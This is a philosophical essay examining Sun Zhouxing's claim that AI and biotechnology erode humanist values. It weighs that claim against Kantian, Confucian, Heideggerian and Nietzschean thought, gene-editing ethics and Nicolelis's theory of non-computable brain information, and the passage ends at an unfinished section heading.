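# Sun Zhouxing on the limits of traditional humanism and the case for a new one

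## Sun Zhouxing and the humanisms in dispute

Sun Zhouxing (孙周兴) is a Chinese philosopher at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou, and many Chinese readers know Martin Heidegger and Friedrich Nietzsche through his translations. In recent years he has turned to technology, arguing that artificial intelligence and biotechnology are weakening values that human beings built over some 2,500 years, when no technology could remake their bodies or minds. Philosophers usually discuss such values under the name of humanism, which covers several doctrines about what human beings are and why they matter. Sun's work bears on both Enlightenment humanism, for which Immanuel Kant is the standard author, and Confucian humanism. Sun calls his own programme "future philosophy" (未来哲学). "New humanism" is an interpreter's label, but a defensible one, since the programme concerns what people should make of themselves.

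### From translation to future philosophy

In *来自哲学与艺术的思考* ("Reflections from Philosophy and Art"), an interview with Su (2026) for the Shanghai business outlet Yicai, Sun says he was in his second year at university in 1981. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Interpreting Heidegger in China*, count him in the first generation of Chinese Heidegger scholars, who started work in the 1980s and 1990s. Su credits him as chief editor of a 30-volume edition of Heidegger and a 14-volume edition of Nietzsche, and says that anyone who studies either philosopher in Chinese cannot avoid his translations.

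Some of Sun's translations are also used outside philosophy. He translates *Ereignis*, a term from Heidegger's late work that English translators give as "event" or "appropriation", as 本有 (*benyou*). In 2018 Sun and Tang Chunshan, who chairs a biotechnology incubator in Shanghai, gave that name to an art space inside the incubator. Sun is also read in German; the database PhilPeople lists a 2025 review of *Logos, Tao und Ereignis*, his book on Heidegger and future thinking.

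*马克思的技术批判与未来社会* (Sun, 2019), an essay on Marx's critique of technology, lists Sun as a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai. He was still there in November 2020, when he told a seminar that he seemed to have caught an "illness" of talking everywhere, as Jiang reports in *技术与未来是一道哲学难题*. The talks became his book *The Philosophy of the Anthropocene*. Zhejiang University's staff page, last updated in September 2022, lists him as a professor in the School of Philosophy who works on German philosophy, art and technology. By July 2026 he also directed the university library and the Institute of Future Philosophy, according to *孙周兴：什么是AI最后的剩余？* (Sun, Li and Wang, 2026), a short report on a lecture.

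Wang and Wang make Sun's move from Heidegger to the future seem less abrupt. They argue that he read Heidegger all along for help with a crisis of modernity that has two connected parts, nihilism and the dominance of technology. If civilisation has entered a technological age, philosophers need new concepts, beginning with time and space. Sun thinks the experience of time as a straight line of progress has dissolved since the middle of the nineteenth century. He proposes "circular time" and "concrete space" instead, and takes the former partly from Nietzsche's eternal recurrence, the idea that everything returns without end. Su states the programme more bluntly, saying that traditional metaphysics is over and that philosophers have to rebuild their subject around technology, digital life and the Anthropocene, the proposed name for a geological age marked by human activity.

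### What the two humanisms hold fixed

Enlightenment humanism is the view that human beings have a special worth grounded in reason and self-government. Kant gave it its sharpest form in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), where he separates price from dignity. A thing has a price if something equivalent can replace it. Kant's examples are skill and diligence at work, which have a market price, and wit and a lively imagination, which have what he calls a fancy price because people enjoy them. A being with dignity has no equivalent, so no amount of anything else can make up for its loss. Kant grounds dignity in autonomy, the capacity of a rational being to give itself the moral law and act from it. He therefore holds that one must never treat a person merely as a means.

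Kant holds that skill has a price rather than a dignity. A machine that outdoes a person at skilled work therefore lowers the price of the work without affecting the person's dignity. His argument also depends surprisingly little on biology, since he writes of rational beings in general and would extend dignity to non-human ones if there were any. But the capacity for self-government has to stay fixed, as does the assumption that everyone has it, however unequal their talents.

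Confucian humanism holds that people become fully human through moral cultivation within family and social relations. Its central word is *ren* (仁), usually translated "humaneness". The *Doctrine of the Mean*, a Confucian classic, plays on the similar sound of *ren* and the word for a human being. It teaches that to be humane is to be human, and that the greatest part of humaneness is love for one's kin. In the *Analects*, the collected sayings of Confucius and his circle, conduct towards parents and elder brothers is the root of *ren*. Confucius tells one student that *ren* is to love others, and another that it is to discipline oneself and return to ritual.

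Both answers describe something a person has to practise. Mencius, writing in the fourth century BCE, thought that everyone is born with moral "sprouts", such as the alarm anyone feels on seeing a child about to fall into a well, and that cultivation makes them grow. Xunzi, a later Confucian, thought that human nature was unruly and that ritual should reshape it. Both thought that moral cultivation takes a lifetime and requires other people.

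So the Confucian picture treats more of ordinary life as fixed than Kant's does. It assumes that people start out much alike, since according to the *Analects* they are close by nature and drift apart through practice. It also assumes a certain life course, in which parents bear and raise children who later look after them and mourn them. Zhang Xianglong, whom Wang and Wang set beside Sun as the other leading Chinese interpreter of Heidegger, built a philosophy on that life course. He used phenomenology, the study of experience as people live through it, to renew Confucian thought. In his analysis, a parent's love and a child's love occupy different places in time but require each other, and the family comes before both the individual and the collective.

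Wang and Wang read this as an indirect criticism of Sun, whose future philosophy begins from the individual and the individual's power to create. The comparison is theirs, and they report no exchange between the two men. Sun is not hostile to Chinese tradition as such. Wang and Wang cite his view that Heidegger and traditional Chinese thinkers are allies in resisting the Western preference for logic, argument and formalisation. The inference that the values Sun thinks are failing include Confucian ethics is fair but thin, because it rests mostly on the fact that a span of 2,500 years reaches back to the lifetime of Confucius.

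Han (2019), in *人工智能时代的人文主义* ("Humanism in the Age of Artificial Intelligence"), defends humanism on the assumption that human nature can change. Han, a philosopher at Peking University, complains that popular opinion contradicts itself, since people deny that human beings must change and yet despair at what AI may become. He replies that human beings raise their own intellectual powers as they invent and improve AI, and that from now on they must consciously take part in their own evolution. Sun and Han agree that technology is changing human beings, but they disagree about whether the humanist tradition can accommodate this change.

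### Heidegger's objection

In 1946 the French philosopher Jean Beaufret asked Heidegger how to give the word "humanism" back its meaning. In his reply, published the next year as the "Letter on Humanism", Heidegger questions whether the word is worth keeping. He traces humanism back to educated Romans, who set the *homo humanus*, the man formed by Greek learning, against the barbarian. Renaissance scholars revived that ideal, and Christians, Marx and Jean-Paul Sartre each had their own account of how people achieve their proper humanity. These humanists differ widely, but in Heidegger's view they all assume that a human being is a rational animal, a living creature that also has reason. That definition already contains an interpretation of life, of reason and of what it is for anything to be, which humanists do not examine. Heidegger concludes that every humanism either rests on a metaphysics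 or becomes the ground of one.

Heidegger objects that humanism sets the dignity of human beings too low, because it treats them as one kind of object among others with an additional feature. He insists that this is not a plea for inhumanity. For Heidegger, human beings are distinctive because they stand open to being, so that things can matter and make sense to them. He calls this "ek-sistence" and describes the human being as the shepherd of being rather than its master.

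One can reply that Heidegger has swapped one unargued definition for another. Ek-sistence still sets human beings apart from all other animals, and he offers little to persuade someone who doubts that it does. His survey is also entirely European. The "rational animal" formula roughly fits Kant but hardly fits *ren*, which defines people through their relations. A Heideggerian could still ask a Confucian why kinship should settle what a human being is, but the letter does not contain that argument. Wang and Wang report Zhang's observation that when the later Heidegger writes about "home" he means the home of being, with no parents or children in it.

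Sun takes from Heidegger a suspicion of essences. Wang and Wang explain that Heidegger found two lines in Western metaphysics, one centred on essence (what a thing is) and one on existence (that it is, and how), and that Sun places Heidegger on the side of existence. This fits a little awkwardly with the "Letter on Humanism", where Heidegger answers Sartre's claim that existence precedes essence by saying that a reversed metaphysical statement is still a metaphysical statement. Wang and Wang acknowledge that Heidegger claimed to have left both lines behind, but they agree with Sun's placement and add that a philosophy of existence can narrow into an extreme subjectivism.

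The letter also treats technology as a destiny within the history of being, more than a set of tools. Thomson (2025), in *Heidegger on Technology's Danger and Promise in the Age of AI*, finds Heidegger already preoccupied in 1951 with how technology transforms people and their worlds. In the following years, Heidegger answered that modern technology is a way of seeing in which everything, including people, appears as stock to order and use. He recommended *Gelassenheit*, a composure that lets things be, together with openness to what one does not understand. Sun's practical advice is very similar. In *【大咖观点】浙大教授孙周兴：人类被AI取代的未来，还远吗？* (2026), an interview that Sina (新浪网) carried in July 2026 but that seems to date from 2024, he says he reminds himself to stay open, including to contradictions, and to relax, for which he uses the English words "let be".

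### Nietzsche's two figures

In an 1887 notebook entry, Nietzsche wrote that nihilism means the highest values lose their value, the goal is missing, and the question "why?" has no answer. For centuries Europeans had based their values on a world beyond this one. Christian morality trained them to be truthful, and truthful people eventually stopped believing in that world. Nietzsche called this loss "the death of God" and thought most of his contemporaries had not yet noticed it.

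Wang Min'an, in *尼采如何对待启蒙？* ("How Does Nietzsche Treat the Enlightenment?"), shows that Nietzsche regarded Enlightenment philosophy, with Kant as its representative, as a new stage of Platonism, the belief in a true world superior to the one people perceive. In Plato's version the wise and virtuous could reach that world, but by Kant's time nobody could know it, and it survived as a source of duty. If Nietzsche is right, Kantian dignity rests on the same belief in a true world as the religion it was supposed to outlast. Sun makes the same diagnosis in his own terms when he tells Sina that natural humans made up the idea of a single absolute truth, chiefly through traditional philosophy and religion.

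*Thus Spoke Zarathustra*, which Nietzsche began to publish in 1883, imagines what might come afterwards. The prophet Zarathustra comes down from a mountain and announces the overhuman (*Übermensch*) to a crowd in a marketplace, which laughs. *超人的影子？* ("The Overhuman's Shadow?"), in the Shanghai newspaper *Wenhui Bao* (文汇报, 2020), explains that Zarathustra then changes tactics. He believes that after the death of God people can only move towards the overhuman or towards the last human. Having failed to persuade the crowd to want the overhuman, he describes the last human, hoping to disgust them. Last humans want warmth, health, and a little pleasure by day and a little by night, and they believe they have invented happiness. But the crowd begs Zarathustra to make them into last humans.

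The overhuman is harder to define, and readers have interpreted it to suit their needs. Li Shicen, who published a Chinese book on Nietzsche in 1931, hoped the idea would cure a nation he found listless and too fond of comfort. Liu (2020), in *何为尼采“虚无主义”的隐微义* (on the hidden meaning of Nietzsche's nihilism), rejects the popular image of a superior being who uses other people as raw material. Liu's overhuman is a wise person who takes on great tasks and leaves ordinary people room to think and act in their own way. Liu also denies that Nietzsche's nihilism simply means "everything is empty". In both readings, the overhuman creates values after the old ones have lost their authority, and does not need a stronger body or a faster brain to do so.

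The last human has been studied less, though the figure may matter more for Sun's subject. *Wenhui Bao* follows the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, who took the last human to be the typical citizen of a liberal democracy. This citizen has desires and reason but has lost *thymos*, Plato's word for the spirited part of the soul that seeks honour and will risk life for it. Such people calculate well and satisfy their wants. The essayist adds that their reason is only an instrument of desire, far from the self-government Kant had in mind. Fukuyama was still willing to defend the last human's world. Sun uses the figure in a more physiological sense. He tells Sina that humanity's natural powers will keep declining into what Nietzsche called decadence, while another way of existing opens up alongside it.

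### Two of Sun's terms

Sun uses "natural humans" (自然人类) to mean people whose bodies and minds technology has not remade. The term contrasts with technicisation, which he explains as "denaturalisation" in the essay on Marx. The boundary is loose, since he also tells Sina that the mobile phone has become an important part of the body.

The "rule of technology" (技术统治) is a condition in which no other force can resist or direct technology. The Chinese term can also mean technocracy, government by technical experts, but Sun has no ruling group in mind. Technology now looks to him like an autonomous system. He asks whether Elon Musk, Jensen Huang or Bill Gates is driving it, and answers yes and no.

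## Why Sun thinks inherited values fail when body and mind are remade

Sun's case against inherited values starts from the idea that if nobody clearly drives technology, nobody can keep it out of the human body and mind. The case is spread across several texts, mainly the 2019 essay on Marx, the 2020 book *The Philosophy of the Anthropocene* (人类世的哲学) and the interview in Sina. Yitiao (一条), a Chinese lifestyle outlet, produced the interview together with Fudan University's philosophy school and the milk brand Telunsu. Two details confirm that it dates from 2024. The introduction cites a McKinsey report from "last year" on automating 60 to 70 per cent of work, which was published in June 2023, and the interviewer treats Sora, a video generator that OpenAI announced in February 2024, as a recent marvel.

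Put in order, the argument runs as follows:

1. AI and biotechnology are changing the human mind and the human body together.
2. Natural humans made the values that people have inherited from the past 2,500 years, and those values suit the way natural humans perceive and live.
3. No force can now resist technology, so the change will continue.
4. The inherited values have therefore begun to lose their hold, and will go on losing it.

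Sun makes most of this argument to Yitiao in a few sentences. It depends on the claim that the old values suit only natural humans, but he is least explicit about why that should be so.

### Changed minds and weakened values

In the essay on Marx, Sun says that AI and biotechnology are speeding up a double technicisation, in which mind and body both become less natural, and that a new form of human being will emerge soon. In his account, the mind is already being technicised, largely without brain implants. He tells Yitiao that people should stop picturing AI as a humanoid robot, because it is a system of computation and algorithms that they entered long ago through their phones and computers. He estimates that the phone takes up about a third of daily life, and cites survey data in which more than a tenth of university students read no printed book in a year. He tells Su that people spent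 0.01 per cent of their time online in 1981 and more than 60 per cent in 2024. The 2024 figure looks high for humanity as a whole, but the share has almost certainly risen.

Sun has also become more certain about AI. Jiang reports that in 2020 he placed humanity at the stage of "weak" AI, still far from "strong" AI. In November 2026 he told Su that AI surpasses people both physically and intellectually. On the day they spoke, a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced jointly with the company's model Claude.

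But a machine can surpass people without changing them. Han separates a change in what people are, through edited genes or implants, from a change in their relative position. His example of the latter is AlphaGo Zero, a program that started from the rules of Go, trained against itself and beat the best human players. A Go master who loses to it still has the same body and mind. Edited genes and brain implants do alter the person, so they are the real test of the idea that old values presuppose natural humans. Phones fall somewhere between these technologies and AlphaGo Zero.

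Sun comes closest to defending that idea when he talks about digital existence. He tells Yitiao that it no longer follows natural humans' habits of perception, and that number systems, logic, time and truth all work differently in it. In his view, anyone who applies the old rules there will be out of place and unable to tell true from false. When the interviewer brings up *The Truman Show*, the 1998 film about a man who discovers that his home town is a television set, Sun replies that people lived in such a world long before AI. But he doubts that natural humans can now walk out of it, as Truman eventually does.

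This argument is about knowledge, and it does not apply to ethics without further support. If people can no longer trust what they see in a video, honesty does not necessarily matter less to them, and they may well need it more.

Sun claims that nothing can resist technology, which he calls humanity's settled fate. But he also tells Yitiao that everyone has a responsibility to speak up about it and join the discussion as a citizen, which would have little point if discussion could change nothing. He may mean only that no force can stop technology as a whole. That is easier to believe, but it means inherited values could still govern particular uses of technology.

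Sun concludes that technology has weakened (削弱) the old values and will weaken them further. He could mean that fewer people live by them, or that people no longer have good reason to. His remarks about phones and reading habits support only the first claim.

### Marx's ideal and the end of natural humans

Sun does not think the outcome has to be bad. The 2019 essay links Marx's critique of technology to his account of alienated labour, in which workers lose control over what they make and over their own activity. Sun ends the essay by suggesting that the coming civilisation may approach Marx's ideal society. This would most likely happen through machines taking over the labour. Sun tells Su that AI's superiority can be seen as a liberation, since writing and painting are tiring, and that the difficulty is what people do once they are free.

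This is hard to reconcile with the rest of Sun's argument, because Marx's ideal is itself an inherited value. In his manuscripts of 1844, Marx described communism as "fully developed naturalism" and equated it with humanism. Sun expects people to reach this ideal by becoming less natural. If people can still use it to judge which futures are better after technology has remade them, then at least one value made by natural humans will outlive them. Sun could answer that he is only predicting that the future will resemble Marx's ideal, not praising the resemblance, but the word "ideal" makes that hard to accept.

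A year later Sun sounded darker. In Jiang's account of the 2020 book, Sun borrows an example from the sociologist Georg Simmel's theory of money. Metal coins stood in for goods, then paper for metal, and now online payment for paper. Sun asks whether humans will turn virtual next. He also discusses Henry Kissinger's 2018 essay on how the Enlightenment ends, in which Kissinger warns that AI may change human thinking and values while pursuing the goals people set for it. The most striking remark in the review is that if people reach immortality through AI, humanity will in effect already be extinct.

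The remark is not in quotation marks, so the wording may be Jiang's, and no argument is given for it. It does make sense in Sun's vocabulary, because natural humans die, so a world of immortals would contain no natural humans even if nobody had been killed. On that reading, the "new human form" of 2019 and the "extinction" of 2020 are the same event. That event would not necessarily be a catastrophe, since a person who stopped ageing at forty would keep the same friends, memories and projects, and would not think that humanity had died out.

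### Whose values does Sun mean?

A few searches pairing Sun's name with the Chinese words for humanism (人文主义), new humanism (新人文主义) and Confucianism (儒家) found no passage in which he lists Confucian ethics among the failing values or calls for a new humanism, though one may exist. Speaking with Yitiao, he refers to "traditional philosophy and religion" without naming a school. At Fudan in 2026, according to Sun, Li and Wang, he was still interested in a defence of "natural humans". He does tell Su that creative work needs 人文涵养, a grounding in the humanities, but he explains this as the ability to keep questioning and constructing, an intellectual skill fairly different from moral cultivation in the Confucian sense.

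We can therefore only infer from the round figure of 2,500 years that Sun's argument applies to Confucianism. The figure fits the philosopher Karl Jaspers's "Axial Age", the period in which China, India and Greece all produced lasting traditions of thought, at least as well as it fits any one of those traditions. If Sun means all of them, he includes Confucian ethics, but he has not said what in particular is wrong with it.

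### A longer life for a child not yet born

Gene editing is a good test case. Sun tells Yitiao that it may bring long life and may also contaminate the human gene pool beyond anyone's control, and asks whether he should support or oppose it. He raises this right after wondering whether to replace a phone he has used for two or three years, and he answers neither question. He says people meet such puzzles every day and are often at a loss.

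Han distinguishes editing ordinary body cells, where the changes end with the patient, from editing reproductive cells, where they pass to later generations. Sun's worry about the gene pool concerns the second kind. Suppose doctors can edit an embryo so that the child will probably live to 150, but the edit carries a small, unknown risk of harming descendants several generations later.

A Kantian would first ask whether the parents are using the child merely as a means. They do not seem to be, since extra decades are useful for almost any purpose the child might adopt. Han reports a tougher objection from Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who rebuilt Kant's ethics around communication. Habermas argues that if parents select a child's traits, someone else has fixed part of who the child is. The child cannot undo this, and so cannot fully see itself as the author of its own life. Hans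 Jonas, a German-born philosopher of technology, would allow biotechnology only to prevent hereditary disease. It is unclear whether that would permit extending the child's life, because people disagree about whether ageing is a disease.

Sun would probably object that there is nobody to hold to these prohibitions. When Yitiao asks about artists who sue over AI copying their styles, he predicts that they will lose because they will not even be able to find the "subject" responsible. That objection fits gene editing badly, because a court has already held someone responsible for it. In November 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited embryos that became twin girls, and in December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison. One conviction does not end research on heritable editing, and Sun may still be right about the long run, but in this case older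 ideas about what one may do to a child had some force.

Sun could reply more convincingly that the Kantian, who has to guess what the child would agree to, imagines someone much like the parents. A person with 150 years to live may think differently about risk, marriage or work, so the parents would be relying on the imagined consent of a natural human who will never exist. This is a problem for Habermas, but less so for Kant, who asks only that the child be able to set its own ends.

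A Confucian would think first about the line of descent. The *Classic of Filial Piety* teaches people not to injure their bodies, which they received from their parents, and Mencius calls having no descendants the worst failure of filial duty. An unknown risk to great-grandchildren should therefore weigh heavily. A Confucian would not object to long life itself. Confucius says he was seventy before he could follow his heart's desires without overstepping what was right, and people who learn more slowly might welcome the extra time. But longer lives would change the family. A son might be 120 before he mourned his father, and five or six generations might be alive at once, each owing deference to those above.

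Confucians have some freedom to adjust. Huang Yushun, a philosopher at Shandong University, points out in *“精神人文主义”平议* (2023), an appraisal of "spiritual humanism", that Confucius allowed additions to and subtractions from ritual. Huang takes this as a basis for reforming institutions. Rules for a family of six living generations would be a large addition, but care for parents would not obviously lose its meaning.

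Sun could challenge cultivation more strongly, since it requires lifelong learning. He tells Yitiao that brain–computer interfaces, once they work, will force people to redefine both teaching and learning. He has already given up one of his own courses, which drew about a thousand students over seven or eight years in the classroom and about 200,000 in four years online. If an interface could install courtesy overnight, years of practice might look pointless. A Confucian can answer that manners installed by an engineer would not count, because Confucius says in the *Analects* that the practice of *ren* comes from oneself and not from others. The longevity edit also would not install manners, so the child would still have to learn how to behave and would have more time to do it.

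A current Confucian reply addresses only half of Sun's challenge. *现代化变局中，不同文明何以安身、立命、共荣？* (Shi, Li and Zhou, 2026) covers a September 2026 forum in Qufu, Confucius's home town. There, Wang Bo of Peking University argued that people have flesh-and-blood bodies and real feelings, which machines can hardly replace, and that humane values should guide technology. This is a reasonable answer to worries about chatbots, but it does not address gene editing, which changes the flesh-and-blood body itself.

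### Can humanism change with human nature?

Han defends humanism but accepts part of Sun's argument. He agrees that humanists have so far assumed that human biology has stayed the same since the species appeared, and he calls their doctrine "*Homo sapiens* humanism" (智人人文主义). But he thinks humanism has always been about people making a new image of themselves. In his view, dignity also has a history, because earlier generations had to develop the dignity people enjoy today. He thinks that fixing it in its present form would underestimate human beings.

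He supports this by imagining that the earliest modern humans had debated cooking, housing and clothes as people now debate gene editing. Cooked food would give them larger brains and longer lives, and might make some much cleverer than the rest. Clothes would offend their taste for the naked body and give wearers an advantage in the cold. If they had refused these changes in order to stay as they were, there would now be no civilisation to defend.

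The cooking example shows less than Han wants. The descendants of people who cooked are bound to approve of cooking, and the descendants of edited people may likewise approve of editing, whatever they have lost. Han also concedes that the coming changes are far larger than any since modern humans appeared. The example does show that "it would change human nature" is not a sufficient objection. This counts against Jonas and against anyone who concludes too quickly that values fail because human nature has changed.

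Han gives a stronger argument for Sun's view than Sun does. If people could store and swap memories through a brain–computer interface, one body might have several identities, and several bodies might share one. Theories of free will assume a natural individual with a single identity, and Han admits that they could not account for such cases. He expects law, morality and everyday agreements to lose their basis. Yet he concludes that autonomy will remain a fundamental human trait. Holding both views requires a new account of autonomy, which he does not provide.

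A change in human nature can cancel a value if it removes something the value depends on. Swappable memories might do that to Kantian autonomy, because nobody could say whose promise it was or who had to keep it. The longevity edit would leave autonomy intact, since a child who lives to 150 still has one memory and one life, can still deliberate, and has the same claim to respect as anyone else. Other values would still hold but require different things. Equality would require more if only the rich could buy the edit, and Han argues for giving everyone access rather than banning the technology. If parents never died, the duty to mourn them would never arise, but that would not show the duty was mistaken. Sun does not distinguish between these outcomes when he says that values weaken, and most of his evidence fits the milder ones.

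### Tu Weiming's renewal and Huang's objection

The Confucian philosopher Tu Weiming wants to renew the tradition that Sun's argument seems to dismiss. In 2014 he proposed a "spiritual humanism" (精神人文主义). As Huang explains, Tu opposes it to materialism and to a secular humanism that relies on instrumental reason, which finds means to given ends. Tu's humanism centres on *ren*, which covers four relations: a person's body and mind should form a whole, and the person should be in harmony with the community, nature and Heaven.

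Tu's diagnosis of modern life is close to Sun's. Tu thinks external systems have become so strong that people take for granted that the self must adapt to the world. But Sun tells Yitiao that people should adapt to a fragmented world ruled by technology, whereas Tu wants them to recover an inner life from which they can shape the world. Huang finds Tu too general. He argues that people should sometimes adapt, for instance when a premodern society is becoming modern, and that people who want to bring back the past should not remake the world to fit their ideas.

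Huang's main objection concerns Heaven (天), which he takes to be a sacred power beyond human beings. Tu says the deepest values come from Heaven, but also that each person discovers them within and nobody imposes them from outside. Huang thinks Tu can hold both views only by putting the human self in Heaven's place. He traces this move to the Neo-Confucians of the Song and Ming dynasties, who in his view usurped Heaven, while Confucius and Mencius served it. He doubts that early Confucianism was a humanism and prefers to call it "tianism". When he describes Tu's position as a philosophy of the subject, he quotes Heidegger in a translation by Chen Xiaowen and Sun Zhouxing.

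Their disagreement affects how widely Sun's argument applies, though neither man is writing about gene editing. A technology that remakes the mind can alter the source of Confucian values if that source is the human heart and mind, as in Huang's reading of Tu, but not if it is a Heaven beyond human beings. A Confucian who appeals to Heaven to answer Sun has to defend belief in it. Sun thinks natural humans made up absolute truth through philosophy and religion, and he would probably say they made up Heaven too.

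## What Sun thinks AI cannot take over, and what should follow

Sun does offer a defence of natural humans, which he takes from Miguel Nicolelis, a Brazilian neuroscientist who helped to invent brain–machine interfaces. In a talk on "Humans and AI Technology" at a philosophy conference at Fudan University in Shanghai in the summer of 2026, Sun asked what AI's "last remainder" (最后的剩余) is, the part of human life that AI cannot enter. According to Sun, Li and Wang, he answered with Nicolelis's distinction between Shannon information and Gödelian information.

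### Two kinds of information

In his 1948 theory of communication, the engineer Claude Shannon measured a message by how improbable it is. A message with probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so the result of a fair coin toss carries one bit. He deliberately left meaning out. In a standard eight-bit code, "Your parcel came" and "Your mother died" both take up 128 bits, and a phone handles them in the same way. But when a person reads the second message, her heart races, her throat tightens, and years later she may still remember the room she was standing in. Nicolelis would count these changes as Gödelian information.

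He set out the idea in *The Relativistic Brain* (2015), which he wrote with the mathematician Ronald Cicurel. A blogger's summary of the book, *Miguel Nicolelis and Ronald Cicurel on the Human Mind* (2016), explains that Gödelian information can carry meaning and is inseparable from its material. Anyone can copy a file between computers without losing anything, but Nicolelis and Cicurel think that a brain has no such division between software and hardware. Its neurons fire in a roughly digital way, but together they produce electromagnetic fields, which vary continuously and act back on the neurons. In their view, pain, dreams and consciousness depend on these fields, and no digital computer can reproduce them.

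Sun draws the line in much the same place, between digital computation and the continuous, biochemical processes of a living body, which carry what he calls information about lived experience. His examples are art, philosophy and non-technical knowledge. These are odd choices, because a book of philosophy is a string of characters that any computer can store. If philosophy contains anything Gödelian, it must be in the thinking rather than the book.

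### Can a computer copy what is continuous?

The contrast with Shannon is weaker than it looks, because his theory also covers continuous signals. If a signal contains no frequency above B cycles a second, an engineer who measures it slightly more than 2B times a second can rebuild the whole curve from those measurements. Noise limits a channel with bandwidth B, signal power S and noise power N to at most B log₂(1 + S/N) bits a second. If the bandwidth is 1,000 cycles a second and the signal is a thousand times as powerful as the noise, the limit is about 10,000 bits a second. The signal may contain finer detail, but the receiver can't tell it from noise. Brains are noisy too, so the same should hold for signals between neurons.

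*Toward a formal theory for computing machines made out of whatever physics offers* states that a Turing machine, the abstract model of a digital computer, can simulate any physical system if we know its defining equations. Physicists have known the equations for electromagnetic fields since the nineteenth century, and engineers routinely simulate these fields.

Nicolelis has several replies. In an interview from about 2015, he told Miles that people misuse the Church–Turing thesis, which is about what anyone could work out by following rules, not about nature. He is right, and mathematicians have proved that some functions are not computable, but nobody has shown that a brain computes one. He also argues that nobody can reverse-engineer what evolution produced, because evolution is a long series of random events that could never happen again. This argument is weaker, because in 2002 biologists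 built a working poliovirus from its published sequence without repeating its evolution.

His best reply, given in The Mind of the Universe's filmed interview *Miguel Nicolelis*, is that digital processes can approximate analogue ones but cannot emulate them. Small errors do grow in a chaotic system, which is why nobody can forecast the weather months ahead. A digital copy of someone's brain would therefore soon have different thoughts from the original. But it might still be thinking, just as identical twins both think even though their thoughts differ.

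The theory also lacks experimental support. Pacífico and Dantas (2023), who admire the book, say the theory still needs extensive testing, and Singularity Weblog's *Miguel Nicolelis and Ronald Cicurel* mentions 23 predictions that could falsify it. One is that certain bundles of nerve fibres, which Nicolelis and Cicurel call biological coils, stop working in deep sleep and under anaesthesia. Confirming this would link the fields to consciousness but would not show that the fields are non-computable.

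Sun can still argue that a machine might simulate an experience without having it. A simulated storm makes nobody wet, and a perfect simulation of grief might involve no grief. In one of Nicolelis's own experiments, his team put paralysed patients in a robotic exoskeleton with pressure sensors in its feet, and relayed each footfall to the skin of the patient's arm. The patients felt that they were walking on their own legs, and could tell grass from sand or hot asphalt. The equipment could encode everything that distinguished sand from grass, but as far as anyone knows, only the patients felt the sand.

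### What Gödel's theorem adds

Nicolelis tells Miles that the logician Kurt Gödel showed that mathematicians need intuition as well as numbers. Gödel's 1931 result is narrower. For any consistent formal system F that contains basic arithmetic and whose proofs a machine can check, Gödel constructed a sentence G that is true exactly when F cannot prove it. If F could prove G, F could also prove that G is provable in F, which amounts to proving that G is false, and F would be inconsistent. So F cannot prove G, and G is therefore true.

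The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1959 that minds are not machines. Whatever formal system someone offers as a model of a mathematician's mind, he argued, the mathematician can see that the system's Gödel sentence, G, is true, but the system cannot prove it. The physicist Roger Penrose later developed the argument.

Most logicians reply that the mathematician has seen only that G is true *if F is consistent*. F can prove that conditional as well. To conclude that G itself is true, she would have to know that F is consistent, and she has no obvious way of knowing this about a system complicated enough to model her own mind. People also contradict themselves, so the right model of a person may be inconsistent.

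Penrose answered in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) by considering only the results that mathematicians hold beyond doubt. He argued that if they learned that their firmest methods amounted to F, they would have to trust F, and would then accept a sentence that F cannot prove. This avoids everyday human error, but it assumes that mathematicians can be certain that their methods as a whole never go wrong. The philosopher David Chalmers pointed out that such certainty leads to contradiction even in a mind that is not a machine. Gödel concluded more carefully in 1951 that either the mind surpasses every machine or there are mathematical problems that nobody can ever solve.

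Even if Penrose were right, his argument would do little to support Sun's, because it concerns proofs in arithmetic and has no bearing on grief or painting. Mathematics is also an unpromising place to look for something AI cannot take over, now that a mathematician at Anthropic has announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude. Gödel's theorem does not really belong on the continuous side of Sun's line, because incompleteness arises in the arithmetic of whole numbers. The logician Alfred Tarski proved that the elementary theory of the real numbers, the usual model of continuous quantity, is complete, and that a machine can decide every statement in it. *Gödelian embodied self-referential genomic intelligence* also looks for Gödel's self-reference in the genome, which is a digital code, and criticises those who treat biology as non-digital.

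### Outsourced thinking

Sun's lecture also contained a warning that does not depend on Gödel. A second short report, which Sina carried in July 2026, covers "cognitive outsourcing" (认知外包), or leaving mental work to machines. It opens by describing this as both a great extension of human abilities and a fatal danger, because human brains will shrink, though those words may be the journalist's. Sun himself says that the reader and the writer in education are no longer who they were, and that people must hold on to questioning, imagination and premonition (预感), a sense of what is coming. He calls art and philosophy humanity's last refuge.

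Nicolelis fears this more than he fears a digital brain. He tells Miles that London taxi drivers, who memorise the city's streets for their licence, have a larger posterior hippocampus than most people, and that drivers who rely on GPS will miss that growth. The example shows that training enlarges part of the brain, but not that skipping the training makes that part smaller than normal. The evidence for lost skill is stronger. Miles mentions two studies, one of pilots and one of doctors, which found that relying on computerised systems weakened their skills.

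People can outsource a task only to a machine that can do it, so the abilities at risk are the ones machines already have. Defending the last abilities that only humans have does nothing to protect those at risk.

### What Sun grants to AI

In the November interview with Su, Sun says AI is bound to surpass people completely "unless we decide to stop it". He no longer believes that AI only rearranges existing material. He calls it a "living body" (活体) in the sense that its output varies in ways nobody planned. If art means unexpected change, he says, AI makes art too. He is planning an exhibition that sets painters against AI, with no labels showing who made which picture.

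His main example is move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Korean Go master Lee Sedol in 2016. Citing a talk by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Sun says the professionals present thought it was a terrible move, but it helped AlphaGo win. He concludes that nobody could explain the move if AI had no consciousness. But AlphaGo's designers can explain it. The program combined a search through possible continuations with networks trained on human games and on games against itself, and it estimated the chance of a human playing the move at about one in ten thousand. The move was original, but we can't tell from that whether AlphaGo experienced anything.

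Sun is more careful about self-awareness. He tells Su that it means knowing that one is looking at someone, not just looking. If that means feedback on one's own behaviour, AI has it. But so does a thermostat, which switches the heating off in response to warmth the heating produced, so the definition is probably too broad. Sun admits that he has not thought the matter through. Two natural humans can reasonably judge each other because they can empathise with each other, but he doubts that people have any standing to judge something that may be tens of thousands of times more powerful.

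This doubt creates a difficulty for his own lecture, because if people cannot judge what AI is like from the inside, they cannot say that it lacks lived experience.

### Should worth depend on what machines cannot do?

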